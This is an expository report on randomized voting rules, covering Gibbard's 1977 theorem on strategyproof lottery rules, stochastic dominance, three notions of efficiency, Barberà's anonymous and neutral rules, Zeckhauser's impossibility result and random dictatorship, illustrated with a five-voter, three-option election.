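# Randomized voting rules and honest voting: random dictatorship, maximal lotteries and the price of strategyproofness

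## Voting rules that end in a lottery

A randomized voting rule uses voters' rankings to assign each option a probability, and a lottery with those probabilities picks the winner. Ancient Athens filled public offices by lot, but the theory is much younger. Brandt's survey *Rolling the Dice* (2017) lists work by Richard Zeckhauser (1969) and Peter Fishburn (1972) among the first formal studies. The central result came in 1977, when the philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out which of these rules never give a voter a reason to submit a false ranking.

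### A five-voter election

Five people have to choose among three options, a, b and c. Their rankings are as follows.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | a | b |

Option c has the fewest first choices, with one vote against two each for a and b, but it beats both of them in head-to-head majority votes. It wins each vote 3 to 2, because its one supporter is joined against a by the two voters who rank b first, and against b by the two who rank a first. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet. The majority margin is the number of voters on the winning side of such a vote minus the number on the losing side, so c has a margin of 1 over each rival. Some elections have no Condorcet winner, because majorities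 can run in a circle (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a). Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, point to strong empirical evidence that real elections usually have one.

Suppose the five voters use the most familiar rule, under which the option with the most first choices wins, and a tie between a and b goes to b. If everyone votes honestly, a and b tie with two first choices each, so b wins. The one voter who ranks c first ranks b last. If that voter moves a to the top of the ballot, a wins 3 to 2, and the voter gets their second choice instead of their last.

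### The theorem for rules without chance

Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this kind of problem is nearly universal. Gibbard (1977) states the result precisely in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance is manipulable, meaning that a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting; or dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favorite among the possible outcomes; or limited to at most two possible outcomes. The theorem holds whether or not ballots may contain ties.

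Both ways of escaping manipulation are unfair. A dictatorship discriminates among voters, and a rule with two possible outcomes excludes every other option in advance. Chance looked like a remedy for this unfairness, and Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) introduce it as one in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*. Chance is also hard to do without. If one voter prefers a, another prefers b, and there are no other options, any rule that picks a winner without using chance has to favor one of the voters or one of the options, while a coin toss treats both voters and both options equally.

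Gibbard also based an argument on ties. Most everyday voting rules settle a tie by drawing lots, so they already mix voting with chance, and Gibbard held that it makes no sense to ask whether such a rule is manipulable until someone specifies how it breaks ties. When lots break them, the rule in effect gives each option a probability of winning. His 1977 theorem narrowly limits how far a rule can pick out the best options in some sensible way, draw among them, and still leave nobody with a reason to lie.

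### Lotteries and rules

A lottery assigns each option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. It is usually written as a weighted sum, so 1/2 a + 1/2 b means a fair coin flip between a and b. Choosing c with certainty is also a lottery, with all the probability on c. The numbers can instead represent shares of time or of a budget divided among the options.

A randomized voting rule takes the voters' rankings and returns a lottery over the options. Gibbard calls this a "decision scheme", and many later papers call it a "social decision scheme". An ordinary voting rule is the special case in which some option always gets probability one. In Gibbard's setting, voters rank the options without ties.

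A rule is anonymous if it treats voters alike, so that swapping two voters' ballots leaves the lottery unchanged. It is neutral if it treats options alike, so that renaming the options on every ballot renames them the same way in the lottery. In the two-voter case above, these conditions together require a and b to have equal probability, because swapping both the voters and the options gives back the original ballots. Unanimity is a weaker demand, requiring only that an option ranked first by every voter wins for certain.

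### How a voter compares two lotteries

A ballot with the ranking a, b, c shows which options the voter likes better but not by how much, and a choice between lotteries can depend on how much. The standard theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, represents a voter's preferences by a utility scale U, which gives each option a number. The expected utility of a lottery p is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

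U(p) = sum over all options x of p(x) · U(x)

The voter prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A scale fits a ranking if it gives higher-ranked options higher numbers, and every ranking has infinitely many scales that fit it.

Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, compare two lotteries for a voter who ranks a first, b second and c third. One gives b for certain, and the other gives each option with probability one third. If the voter values a at 1, c at 0 and b at some number u in between, the first lottery is worth u and the second is worth (1 + u)/3. The voter prefers b for certain exactly when u is above 1/2, meaning b is closer in value to a than to c. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine which lottery the voter prefers.

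Other pairs of lotteries can be ranked without knowing the exact value of u, the utility of b. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) compares 2/3 a + 1/3 c with the even lottery over a, b and c. The first is worth 2/3 and the second is worth (1 + u)/3, so the first is better by (1 − u)/3, which is positive whenever b ranks between a and c.

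Stochastic dominance separates the two situations without using utilities. Lottery p dominates lottery q for a voter if, for every option, p is at least as likely as q to produce that option or one the voter ranks higher.

| Lottery | Chance of a | Chance of a or b | Chance of a, b or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 a + 1/3 b + 1/3 c | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2/3 a + 1/3 c | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

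The bottom row is never below the middle row, so 2/3 a + 1/3 c dominates the even lottery. The top row starts below the middle row and then rises above it, so their lotteries are incomparable, meaning neither dominates the other.

It is no accident that dominance agrees with the utility calculations. One lottery dominates another exactly when it has at least as much expected utility under every scale that fits the ranking. To see why, number the options x₁, x₂, …, xₘ from best to worst for the voter. Write Pₖ for the total probability that p gives to the top k options and Qₖ for the total that q gives them. Rearranging the two sums gives

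U(p) − U(q) = (P₁ − Q₁)(U(x₁) − U(x₂)) + (P₂ − Q₂)(U(x₂) − U(x₃)) + … + (Pₘ₋₁ − Qₘ₋₁)(U(xₘ₋₁) − U(xₘ))

On a scale that fits, every utility gap in this expression is positive. If p dominates q, every probability difference is zero or positive, so the sum is too. If the two lotteries also differ, the sum is strictly positive.

For the other direction, suppose p does not dominate q. Then for some k, Pₖ is less than Qₖ by some amount d. Gibbard's proof gives the top k options utilities from 1 up to just under 1 + d, and the rest utilities from 0 up to just under d, in the order of the ranking. Then q has expected utility at least Qₖ, while p has expected utility less than Pₖ + d, which equals Qₖ. A voter with these utilities therefore strictly prefers q. Such a voter cares a great deal about getting one of the top k options and hardly at all about anything else. Manuel Eberl has proved the equivalence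 in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, as part of a library on randomized voting.

Rankings alone therefore cannot settle any comparison between lotteries that dominance leaves open. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) makes the point that when a planner sees only rankings, the comparisons that dominance settles are exactly the unambiguous ones. It extends this to people who do not maximize expected utility, provided their preferences respect dominance.

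A rule could ask voters for their utilities. In the survey, Brandt doubts this approach because people often do not know their own preferences over lotteries and would report somewhat arbitrary numbers. Asking for utilities would also add few new rules. Brandt (2026), in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*, restates Aanund Hylland's 1980 theorem that, with three or more options, a rule that collects utilities, gives voters no reason to lie and meets a mild efficiency condition must still draw a voter at random and follow that voter's preferences.

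### What it means for honesty to be safe

With everyone else's ballots fixed, a voter's honest ballot leads to some lottery p and a different ballot to some lottery q. The rule is strategyproof if p dominates q for that voter, with equality allowed, for every voter, true ranking, dishonest ballot and combination of other ballots. By the equivalence just proved, this matches Gibbard's definition, under which no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utility scale fits their true ranking. With a strategyproof rule, voters don't need to guess how others will vote.

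Breaking ties by lot does not make the most-first-choices rule strategyproof. In the five-voter election, honest ballots produce a tie between a and b, so each wins with probability 1/2. If the voter who ranks c, a, b puts a first instead, a is certain to win. This raises the chance that c or a wins from 1/2 to 1 and leaves the chance of c at zero, so the voter gains by lying on every scale that fits their ranking.

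The Condorcet rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every option the same probability, fails more subtly. With honest ballots it elects c. If one of the voters with ranking a, c, b submits a, b, c instead, b beats c by 3 to 2, while c still beats a and a still beats b, both by 3 to 2. The majorities now form a cycle, so the rule gives each option probability one third. The voter has exchanged a certain middle option for an even lottery over all three, which is the incomparable pair from before. The voter gains if they value c at less than the midpoint between a and b, and loses if they value it at more.

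Under Gibbard's definition of strategyproofness, this is a successful manipulation because it raises the voter's expected utility on at least one utility scale that fits the voter's ranking. Brandt objects that such a strict definition can disqualify a rule because of contrived and highly unlikely utilities. Weak strategyproofness, a looser standard, forbids only lies that produce a lottery strictly dominating the honest one. Brandt's objection has less force in this example, because a voter could plausibly think the compromise is closer to the worst option than to the best.

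Some rules do meet the strict definition. The simplest is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. A voter's lie affects the result only if that voter's ballot is drawn, and then it can only hurt the voter.

### Three kinds of efficiency

A strategyproof rule can still choose badly, for example by ignoring the ballots and drawing an option at random. The usual minimum standard is efficiency, which requires that no other outcome would suit everybody better. For lotteries, this requirement has three versions.

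Ex post efficiency requires that if every voter ranks some option x above y, then y has probability zero. The condition rules out no lottery in the five-voter election, because each option is somebody's first choice and so none is ranked below another on every ballot. Even a lottery that elects b with certainty is ex post efficient, although b loses both of its head-to-head votes.

SD-efficiency, where SD stands for stochastic dominance, applies to the lottery as a whole and requires that no other lottery dominates it for every voter, strictly for at least one. A four-voter example from Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong shows that an ex post efficient lottery can fail this test. With ties broken to give strict rankings, the ballots are: a, c, b, d; b, d, a, c; a, d, b, c; and b, c, a, d. No option is below another on all four ballots, so the lottery that gives each option probability 1/4 is ex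 post efficient. But each voter ranks one of a and b first and the other third. Replacing the even lottery with 1/2 a + 1/2 b therefore moves a quarter of the probability from each voter's second choice to their first, and another quarter from their fourth to their third, so all four voters gain, whatever their utilities.

Ex ante efficiency, in Gibbard's sense, depends on the voters' actual utilities. A lottery is ex ante efficient if no other lottery gives every voter higher expected utility. In the five-voter example, the coin flip 1/2 a + 1/2 b is SD-efficient. A lottery that dominated it for everyone would have to put probability at least 1/2 on a, to satisfy the voters who rank a first, and at least 1/2 on b, to satisfy those who rank b first, so it would be the same coin flip. Now suppose the four voters who rank a or b first have utility 1 for their favorite, 0 for their last choice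 and v for c. The flip gives each of them an expected utility of 1/2. If v is above 1/2, all four would rather have c for certain, and so would the fifth voter, so the flip is not ex ante efficient. If v is 1/2 or less, the flip is ex ante efficient, because the utilities of a voter who ranks a first and one who ranks b first add up to 1 when a or b wins and to 2v, which is at most 1, when c wins, so no lottery can give both more than 1/2.

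The same ballots are thus compatible with both verdicts, so ex ante efficiency is a demanding requirement for a rule that uses only ballots. To guarantee it, the rule must choose a lottery that is efficient under every set of utilities consistent with the ballots, whereas an SD-efficient lottery needs to be efficient under only one such set. With strict rankings, a rule that is ex ante efficient in Gibbard's sense is also SD-efficient, and an SD-efficient rule is also ex post efficient.

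Papers use different names for SD-efficiency. Brandt and Lederer call it "ex ante efficiency". *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) likewise links "ex-ante efficient" to the existence of utilities that fit the voters' rankings and whose sum the lottery maximizes. Others write "ordinal efficiency" or just "efficiency". The coin flip between a and b is always ex ante efficient in Brandt and Lederer's sense, but it is ex ante efficient in Gibbard's sense only if the voters value c little enough. From here on, this report uses "ex ante efficient" only in Gibbard's sense.

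## Gibbard's 1977 theorem: every strategyproof lottery rule mixes one-voter rules and two-option rules

Gibbard begins with three strategyproof rules, which he describes as unattractive. The first is random dictatorship. The second, the random-pair rule, draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them using the voters' submitted rankings. The third flips a coin to decide which of the other two rules to use.

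In the five-voter election, two voters rank a > c > b, two rank b > c > a, and one ranks c > a > b. The random-pair rule draws each of the three pairs with probability 1/3.

| Pair | Majority vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3 to 2 | a |
| a and c | 2 to 3 | c |
| b and c | 2 to 3 | c |

So c wins with probability 2/3, a with 1/3 and b with 0. Random dictatorship gives 2/5 a + 2/5 b + 1/5 c on the same ballots. The coin-flip rule averages the two lotteries, giving 11/30 a + 6/30 b + 13/30 c.

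*Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* (Zeckhauser, 1973) calculates how much a voter loses by lying under random dictatorship. If one of n voters names y instead of their favorite x, exactly 1/n of the probability moves from x to y, and the other options' probabilities stay the same. The voter loses (U(x) − U(y))/n. Under the random-pair rule, a false ballot changes the outcome only when the draw produces two options that the voter ranked in the wrong order and the voter's ballot decides the vote between them. The voter then gets the option they like less.

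Under the coin-flip rule, an honest ballot is best whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is also best before the flip. The same argument applies to any mixture of strategyproof rules, as long as the mixing probabilities do not depend on the ballots. A lie that raised a voter's expected utility under the mixture would have to raise it under at least one component rule.

### The statement of the theorem

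A unilateral rule is one whose lottery depends on one fixed voter's ballot only. A duple rule can elect only two options, fixed in advance. A rule f is a mixture of rules f₁, …, fₜ if there are positive weights α₁, …, αₜ, adding up to one, such that on all ballots

f = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + αₜfₜ

According to the weak version of Gibbard's theorem, every strategyproof randomized voting rule is a mixture of rules that are each unilateral or duple. Random dictatorship with five voters mixes five unilateral rules, one per voter, with weight 1/5 each. The random-pair rule with three options mixes three duple rules with weight 1/3 each. Gibbard shows by example that the theorem fails if voters may rank options as tied.

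The theorem allows more than those two rules and their mixtures, though people sometimes remember it otherwise. The blog post *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013) corrects this mistake, which an earlier post on the same blog had repeated, and gives two counterexamples. One is a unilateral rule that picks at random among a fixed voter's top k choices. The other is a duple rule that chooses between two fixed options, giving each a probability equal to the share of voters who prefer it. Both are strategyproof, as are a rule that requires a two-thirds majority to replace one fixed option with another and a rule that always elects the same option regardless of the ballots.

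The converse of the weak version is false. Electing a fixed voter's last choice is a unilateral rule, and electing whichever of two options has fewer supporters is a duple rule, but a voter can gain by lying under either one. The full version therefore says that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a mixture of rules that are each localized, nonperverse, and either unilateral or duple. "Localized" and "nonperverse" restrict what happens when a voter swaps two neighboring options, and together they are equivalent to strategyproofness. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2023) shortens the statement by including strategyproofness in the definitions of "unilateral" and "duple".

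The older theorem about rules without chance follows from this one. A strategyproof rule that never uses chance is still a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Each component must give the elected option probability 1, since an average of numbers between 0 and 1 equals 1 only if all of them equal 1. Every component is therefore identical to the rule itself, so the rule is unilateral or duple. A duple rule has at most two possible outcomes. If the rule is unilateral, its one influential voter must always get their favorite among the possible outcomes, because otherwise that voter could submit a ballot that elects it.

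Not every strategyproof lottery rule is a lottery over strategyproof rules without chance. Suppose there are three options and a rule tosses a coin between Ann's first and second choices, whatever the other voters submit. Ann cannot gain by lying. *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (Procaccia 2010) breaks up rules of this type into parts, which here are half "elect Ann's first choice" and half "elect Ann's second choice". But the second part would reward lying if used alone.

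No other lottery over deterministic strategyproof rules reproduces the coin toss either. None of those rules could elect Ann's last choice, so each would have to elect either Ann's favorite overall or her favorite from some fixed pair. Ann's second choice would then win only when the lottery selected the pair containing her second and third choices. Since any pair could be her second and third choices, all three pairs would need probability 1/2, which is impossible.

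*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) studies the same question for rules whose outcome is a set of options. It finds that unanimous, strategyproof random rules are mostly just mixtures of deterministic strategyproof rules. The possible exception is a case with exactly three options, where a wider family of "coalition-weighted" rules also qualifies.

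### Reducing every lie to swaps of neighbors

Gibbard's proof breaks a voter's lie into a series of swaps between adjacent options. Suppose a voter's ballot has x immediately above y, and the voter swaps them. A rule is localized if such a swap never changes the probability of a third option, so whatever probability y gains, x loses. It is nonperverse if the swap never lowers the probability of y, the option that moved up.

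Gibbard words the definition of "localized" differently, but the two versions are equivalent. He requires that if the same set of options fills the top places of two ballots, in any order, then replacing one ballot with the other leaves the set's total probability unchanged. It follows that swapping neighbors x and y does not change the probability of any third option z. The set of options above z is the same before and after the swap, and so is that set with z added. Since neither set's total probability changes, z's probability does not change either. Conversely, a voter can get from one ballot to the other by swapping neighbors within the top set and neighbors below it, and none of these swaps moves probability into or out of the set.

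The five-voter election shows what the condition excludes. Under the random-pair rule, honest ballots give the lottery 1/3 a + 2/3 c. If one of the voters who rank a, c, b submits a, b, c instead, b beats c by 3 to 2. Each option then wins one of its two pairwise votes, so the lottery becomes 1/3 a + 1/3 b + 1/3 c. The swap moves a third of the probability from c to b and leaves a's probability unchanged. Under the Condorcet rule, the same swap replaces a certain win for c with the same even lottery, so the probability of a rises from 0 to 1/3 even though a took no part in the swap.

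Gibbard proves that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is localized and nonperverse. Suppose first that a rule is not localized. Then there are two ballots that have the same set X of options in their top places but give X different total probabilities. If a voter's honest ballot gives X the lower total, the honest lottery does not dominate the other. The voter therefore gains by lying under the utility scale from the proof about dominance, where the voter cares mostly about getting an option in X. In the Condorcet example, X contains only a, and a voter who values c at less than the midpoint between a and b gains by lying.

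Now suppose that a rule is localized but perverse, so some voter who prefers x to y can lower y's probability by ε by raising y above x. No other option's probability changes, so x gains ε and the voter's expected utility rises by ε(U(x) − U(y)), which is positive for any utilities that fit the ranking. One such rule draws a ballot at random and elects its last choice. With five voters, someone who ranks a, c, b can submit a, b, c and shift 1/5 of the probability from b to c.

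For the other direction, suppose a rule satisfies both conditions and a voter considers replacing an honest ballot with a false one. The voter can turn the honest ballot into the false one by swapping neighboring options, first lifting the option that the false ballot ranks first, one place at a time, then the option it ranks second, and so on. For instance, a, c, b becomes b, c, a by lifting b over c, then b over a, then c over a. Options not yet lifted keep their honest order, so each swap lifts some option y over an option x that the voter truly prefers. Each swap therefore moves some amount of probability, possibly zero, from x to y. This never raises the voter's expected utility, so the false ballot can't give the voter a better result than the honest one.

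Zeckhauser had used the core of this argument four years earlier, for rules that ask only for a first choice. Suppose moving a vote from A to B lowered a third candidate C's chance of winning. A voter who slightly prefers A to B but detests C would vote for B, while a voter with the same ranking who sees little difference between B and C would still vote for A. The ballot would no longer reveal the voter's favorite. To prevent this, the rule must give each voter a fixed amount of probability, which goes to whichever candidate they name. Zeckhauser calls such rules probabilistically linear.

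Researchers who study how to assign objects to people by lot use a result closely related to Gibbard's. *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) splits localization into two conditions, one on the objects above the swapped pair and one on those below it. Together with a third condition, on the direction of the change, they are equivalent to strategyproofness in this setting too. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025) applies stronger forms of all three conditions to whole assignments, which gives a requirement strictly stronger than strategyproofness.

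### Taking a strategyproof rule apart

The harder half of the theorem is to decompose an arbitrary strategyproof rule, given only as a table of ballots and lotteries, into unilateral and duple rules. The proof depends on the effect of a swap, meaning the amount of probability that moves from x to y when one voter, say Kim, who ranked y immediately below x, switches the two.

Gibbard first shows that the effect of Kim's swap depends only on Kim's own ballot and on how each other voter ranks x against y. Let another voter, Lee, swap a different pair. That pair leaves out at least one of x and y. Suppose it leaves out y. By localization, Lee's swap doesn't change y's probability, whether or not Kim has lifted y, so Kim's swap still changes y's probability by the same amount. If Lee's pair leaves out x instead, the same reasoning shows that x's loss is unchanged, and x's loss equals y's gain.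 Any change in the others' ballots that preserves each voter's order of x and y is a series of such swaps, so it doesn't change the effect either.

**The two influences add up.** They might still interact, for example if Kim's ballot multiplied the influence of the others. To rule this out, Gibbard compares two elections in which Kim submits the same ballot and the others vote differently. Since only their order of x and y matters, we can suppose that all of the others put x and y in the two bottom places. Kim now swaps x and y by a detour:

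1. Move y down to the bottom.
2. Move x down to just above y.
3. Swap the two.
4. Move y up to where it started.
5. Move x up to just below y.

Follow the gap between y's probability in one election and in the other. While y passes some third option z, everyone else in both elections ranks z above y, so both probabilities change by the same amount and the gap stays the same. While x passes z, y's probability does not change at all. Only the swap at the bottom can change the gap, and the order of Kim's remaining options has no influence there. So when the others change their votes, the effect of Kim's swap changes by the same amount wherever on the ballot Kim makes it. This means the effect is a sum:

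effect = γ(how the others rank x against y) + δ(Kim's own ballot)

The coin-flip rule in a five-voter election illustrates both terms. With probability 1/2 the rule draws a ballot, which is Kim's with probability 1/5. If x was Kim's first choice, the swap therefore moves 1/10 of the probability from x to y. With probability 1/2 the rule instead draws a pair, which is x and y with probability 1/3. If the other four voters split evenly, Kim decides the vote between x and y, so the swap moves another 1/6.

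| Effect of Kim's swap | Others split 2 to 2 on x and y | Others not evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| x was Kim's first choice | 1/10 + 1/6 | 1/10 |
| x was lower on Kim's ballot | 1/6 | 0 |

Gibbard next defines Kim's **unilateral component**, the influence Kim has no matter how the others vote. An option's share of this component is the smallest drop in its probability, over all possible ballots of the others, when Kim moves it to the bottom of the ballot. Under the coin-flip rule, the share is 1/10 for Kim's first choice and 0 for every other option.

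An option climbs from the bottom of Kim's ballot by passing other options one at a time, and the size of each step depends only on how the other voters rank the two options involved. Every other voter can place the climbing option above any selection of its rivals and below the rest, so a single set of ballots makes all the steps as small as possible at once, and the smallest total is the sum of the smallest steps. A swap of x and y therefore changes Kim's component by (smallest possible γ) + δ.

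**The remainder.** Some rules also give an option a fixed probability that it keeps even when every voter ranks it last, as when the rule draws an option from a hat without reading the ballots. This part is constant, so it counts as unilateral. Subtract it from the rule, along with every voter's unilateral component. A swap by Kim then changes what is left by

γ + δ − (smallest γ + δ) = γ − smallest γ

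Only the order of x and y remains from Kim's ballot. The remainder's response to a swap of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two against each other, as in a collection of two-option votes. The difference is never negative, so the remainder is also nonperverse.

**The duple components.** You can find the component for a pair by moving its two options to the bottom of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of them, and checking what probability the remainder gives each. For a and b in the five-voter election, this produces three ballots of c, a, b and two of c, b, a. The coin-flip rule gives 5/6 c + 1/6 a on these ballots. Nobody now ranks a first, so none of its 1/6 comes from a unilateral component. The component for this pair is therefore a majority vote with weight 1/6, which a wins.

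We still need to check that the duple components add up to the whole remainder. An option x at the bottom of every ballot gets nothing from the remainder, and we can lift it from there to its real places one swap at a time. When x passes another option w, the remainder and the component for x and w change by the same amount and no other component changes, so the totals agree at every step. Dividing each nonzero part by its weight turns it into a voting rule, and the weights become the mixing probabilities.

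For the coin-flip rule, the procedure recovers the original recipe. Each of the five voters adds 1/10 to the probability of their first choice, and each of the three pairs adds 1/6 to the probability of its majority winner. In the example, a receives 2/10 + 1/6 = 11/30, b receives 2/10, and c receives 1/10 + 2/6 = 13/30.

### Rules that treat all voters and all options alike

Gibbard's mixtures may favor some options or some voters, for instance by giving one voter a larger chance of being drawn. In *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework* (1979), the economist Salvador Barberà described the strategyproof rules that are anonymous, meaning they favor no voter, and neutral, meaning they favor no option. As Brandt and colleagues state his theorem, these rules are exactly the mixtures of a point voting rule and a supporting size rule.

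Let there be n voters and m options. A point voting rule has a score for each place on the ballot, with a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₘ ≥ 0 and a₁ + … + aₘ = 1/n. An option's probability is the sum of the scores it collects:

p(x) = sum over all voters i of a(place of x on i's ballot)

A supporting size rule looks instead at the number n(x, y) of voters who prefer x to y. It has a score for each possible number of supporters, with bₙ ≥ bₙ₋₁ ≥ … ≥ b₀ ≥ 0, and sets

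p(x) = sum over all other options y of b(n(x, y))

The scores must satisfy bⱼ + bₙ₋ⱼ = 2/(m(m − 1)) for every j. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of options, so each pair receives an equal share of the total probability. Within each pair, the option with more supporters gets at least half of that share.

Averaging shows how this fits with Gibbard's theorem. Renaming the voters and the options does not change an anonymous and neutral rule, so the rule equals its own average over all possible renamings. Averaging its unilateral components in this way gives a point voting rule, in which every voter has the same influence and only an option's place on the ballot counts. Averaging its duple components gives a rule in which every pair is equally likely and only the number of supporters counts.

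The best-known members of the family give noticeably different lotteries in the five-voter election.

| Rule | Scores for n = 5, m = 3 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | places: 1/5, 0, 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Coin flip between a random voter's top two | places: 1/10, 1/10, 0 | 3/10 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Borda-proportional lottery | places: 2/15, 1/15, 0 | 1/3 | 4/15 | 2/5 |
| Copeland-proportional lottery | supporters: 1/3 for three or more, otherwise 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

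The Borda score of an option is the number of options below it on a ballot, added up over all ballots. Here a has 5 points, b has 4 and c has 6, and the Borda-proportional lottery divides the probability in the ratio 5 : 4 : 6. This lottery is also a supporting size rule, with a score of j/15 for j supporters, because it can be run by drawing a voter and a pair of options at random and electing whichever of the two that voter prefers. The order of the draws doesn't affect the result, so the lottery can be described as a mixture of unilateral rules (drawing the voter first) or of duple rules (drawing the pair first). A rule's decomposition is therefore not always unique. Gibbard's procedure assigns all of this lottery to the unilateral components, because every swap moves the same 1/15 whatever the other voters do.

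The Copeland-proportional lottery is the same as the random-pair rule. An option's Copeland score is the number of head-to-head votes it wins, with half a point for a tie. Procaccia shows that drawing a random pair and holding a majority vote, with a coin flip for ties, elects each option with probability equal to its Copeland score divided by the number of pairs. The scores here are 1 for a, 0 for b and 2 for c, out of three pairs. A Condorcet winner wins all m − 1 of its head-to-head votes, so its probability is 2/m. No strategyproof rule can guarantee it a higher probability.

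An option that every voter ranks first also gets only 2/m. With ten options, a unanimous favorite would lose four times out of five, because the draw usually leaves it out. Random dictatorship would always elect it, but gives c only 1/5 in the five-voter election, less than either of the options that c beats. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) shows the same conflict between goals. The best strategyproof rules for electing an option that many voters rank first mix dictatorships, while the best ones for avoiding options that many voters rank last mix majority votes on two options.

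Several researchers have rediscovered the Borda- and Copeland-proportional lotteries. Brandt and colleagues list Heckelman in 2003, Conitzer and Sandholm in 2006, and Procaccia in 2010, all apparently unaware of Barberà's paper.

### Zeckhauser's earlier impossibility result

Zeckhauser's 1973 paper was on nearly the same topic as Gibbard's but, unlike Gibbard's, it let voters report how strongly they feel. It also proposed a point voting rule that extends random dictatorship to full rankings. Each voter puts q ballots for their first choice into the drum, r for their second and s for their third, with q > r > s. Zeckhauser concluded that only variants of random dictatorship lead voters to rank honestly. Gibbard points out that the random-pair rule is a counterexample if "variants" means rules of this kind.

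To find out how strongly voters feel, a rule can make their chances depend on it. Let a voter's favorite be worth 1, the worst option 0 and the middle option y, and let z be the value that the voter reports for the middle option. One of Zeckhauser's schemes gives the favorite a probability of 0.6 − 0.05z² and the middle option 0.25 + 0.1z, with the rest going to the worst. The voter's expected utility is

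0.6 − 0.05z² + y(0.25 + 0.1z)

Its slope in z is 0.1(y − z), so the voter does best by reporting the truth, z = y. But the worst option always keeps a probability of at least 0.10, even if this voter is the only one and would be better off getting their favorite for certain.

Zeckhauser argues that this waste is unavoidable. The main result, Theorem V, is that no voting system in which people vote in their own interest can guarantee an outcome that is both efficient ex ante and nondictatorial. An outcome is "dictatorial" in this paper's unusual sense if it is efficient for one group of voters and so bad for everyone else that none of them could do worse without another of them doing better. With two voters, this includes any outcome that is one voter's favorite and the other's last choice.

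The argument uses two voters and three options. To find an efficient outcome that is not dictatorial, a rule must use the voters' utilities, because two sets of utilities with the same rankings can require different lotteries. To get voters to reveal their utilities, it must give all three options a positive probability, as in the scheme above. But if we plot each option as a point, with one voter's utility on each axis, such a lottery lies inside the triangle the points form. Unless the points fall on a line, some lottery over just two of the options is better for both voters.

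Zeckhauser calls the paper's analysis largely nonmathematical and expects others to make it rigorous. Gibbard notes that neither his result nor Zeckhauser's implies the other. Zeckhauser's result covers ballots that report utilities, which Gibbard's main theorem does not. But it assumes efficiency, while Gibbard's theorem assumes only strategyproofness, and it excludes many more outcomes as dictatorial.

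### Are these mixtures as bad as Gibbard thought?

Gibbard regarded the theorem as bad news. He said its force depends on a judgment outside the mathematics, that any mixture of unilateral and duple rules is "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. Once the lottery selects a rule from the mixture, that rule ignores either every ballot but one or all but two of the options.

More recent authors still describe the result as a serious restriction, but for a different reason. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, interprets the theorems of Gibbard and Barberà to mean that a strategyproof rule must either treat voters or options unfairly or leave a great deal to chance. Lederer considers so much randomness unacceptable in many applications, especially when the ballots point to a clear winner.

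Brandt calls the 1977 theorem much more positive and disagrees that it merely extends the negative results about rules without chance. Random dictatorship can give every voter an equal share of the power that a dictatorship without chance gives to one person, and people already use versions of random dictatorship to allocate objects fairly. Gibbard's verdict does seem too sweeping for a class that contains both a fixed dictator and an equal draw among all voters. The objection that a rule may ignore unanimous preferences applies to the random-pair rule but not to random dictatorship. With three or more options, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that are ex post efficient.

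## Random dictatorship: drawing one voter and following that ballot

When there are at least three options, only random dictatorships are both strategyproof and ex post efficient. This is the first corollary of the 1977 theorem, and Gibbard credits it to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. The voters may have different chances of being drawn, as long as these are fixed before anyone votes.

The proof starts by decomposing the rule into a mixture of unilateral and duple parts, each with a positive weight. If the rule gives an option probability zero on some ballots, so does every part, because a positive probability in any part would make the total positive.

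A duple part can elect only two options, x and y. If every voter ranks a third option z first, ex post efficiency gives x and y probability zero, so the part has nothing it can elect. The rule therefore has no duple parts. This argument requires a third option, because with only two, a majority vote is a duple rule that is both strategyproof and ex post efficient.

Suppose a unilateral part depends only on Kim's ballot, and Kim ranks x above y. If the other voters all do the same, y gets probability zero. Since their ballots don't affect this part, it gives y zero however they vote. The same is true of every option except Kim's first choice, because Kim ranks each of them below some other option. The part therefore always picks Kim's first choice, which makes it a dictatorship, and the total weight of Kim's parts is the probability of drawing Kim.

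Conversely, every random dictatorship is ex post efficient. It elects only first choices, and an option that everyone ranks below some other option is nobody's first choice.

### Weaker assumptions that lead to the same rule

Unanimity can replace ex post efficiency in the theorem, although it applies only when all voters share a favorite. The argument against duple parts still works, since every voter in it ranks z first. For a unilateral part, suppose Kim's is the ballot it uses and Kim ranks x first. If everyone else did too, x would have to win for certain, so Kim's part must elect x for certain. Because that part uses only Kim's ballot, it elects x whatever the others submit.

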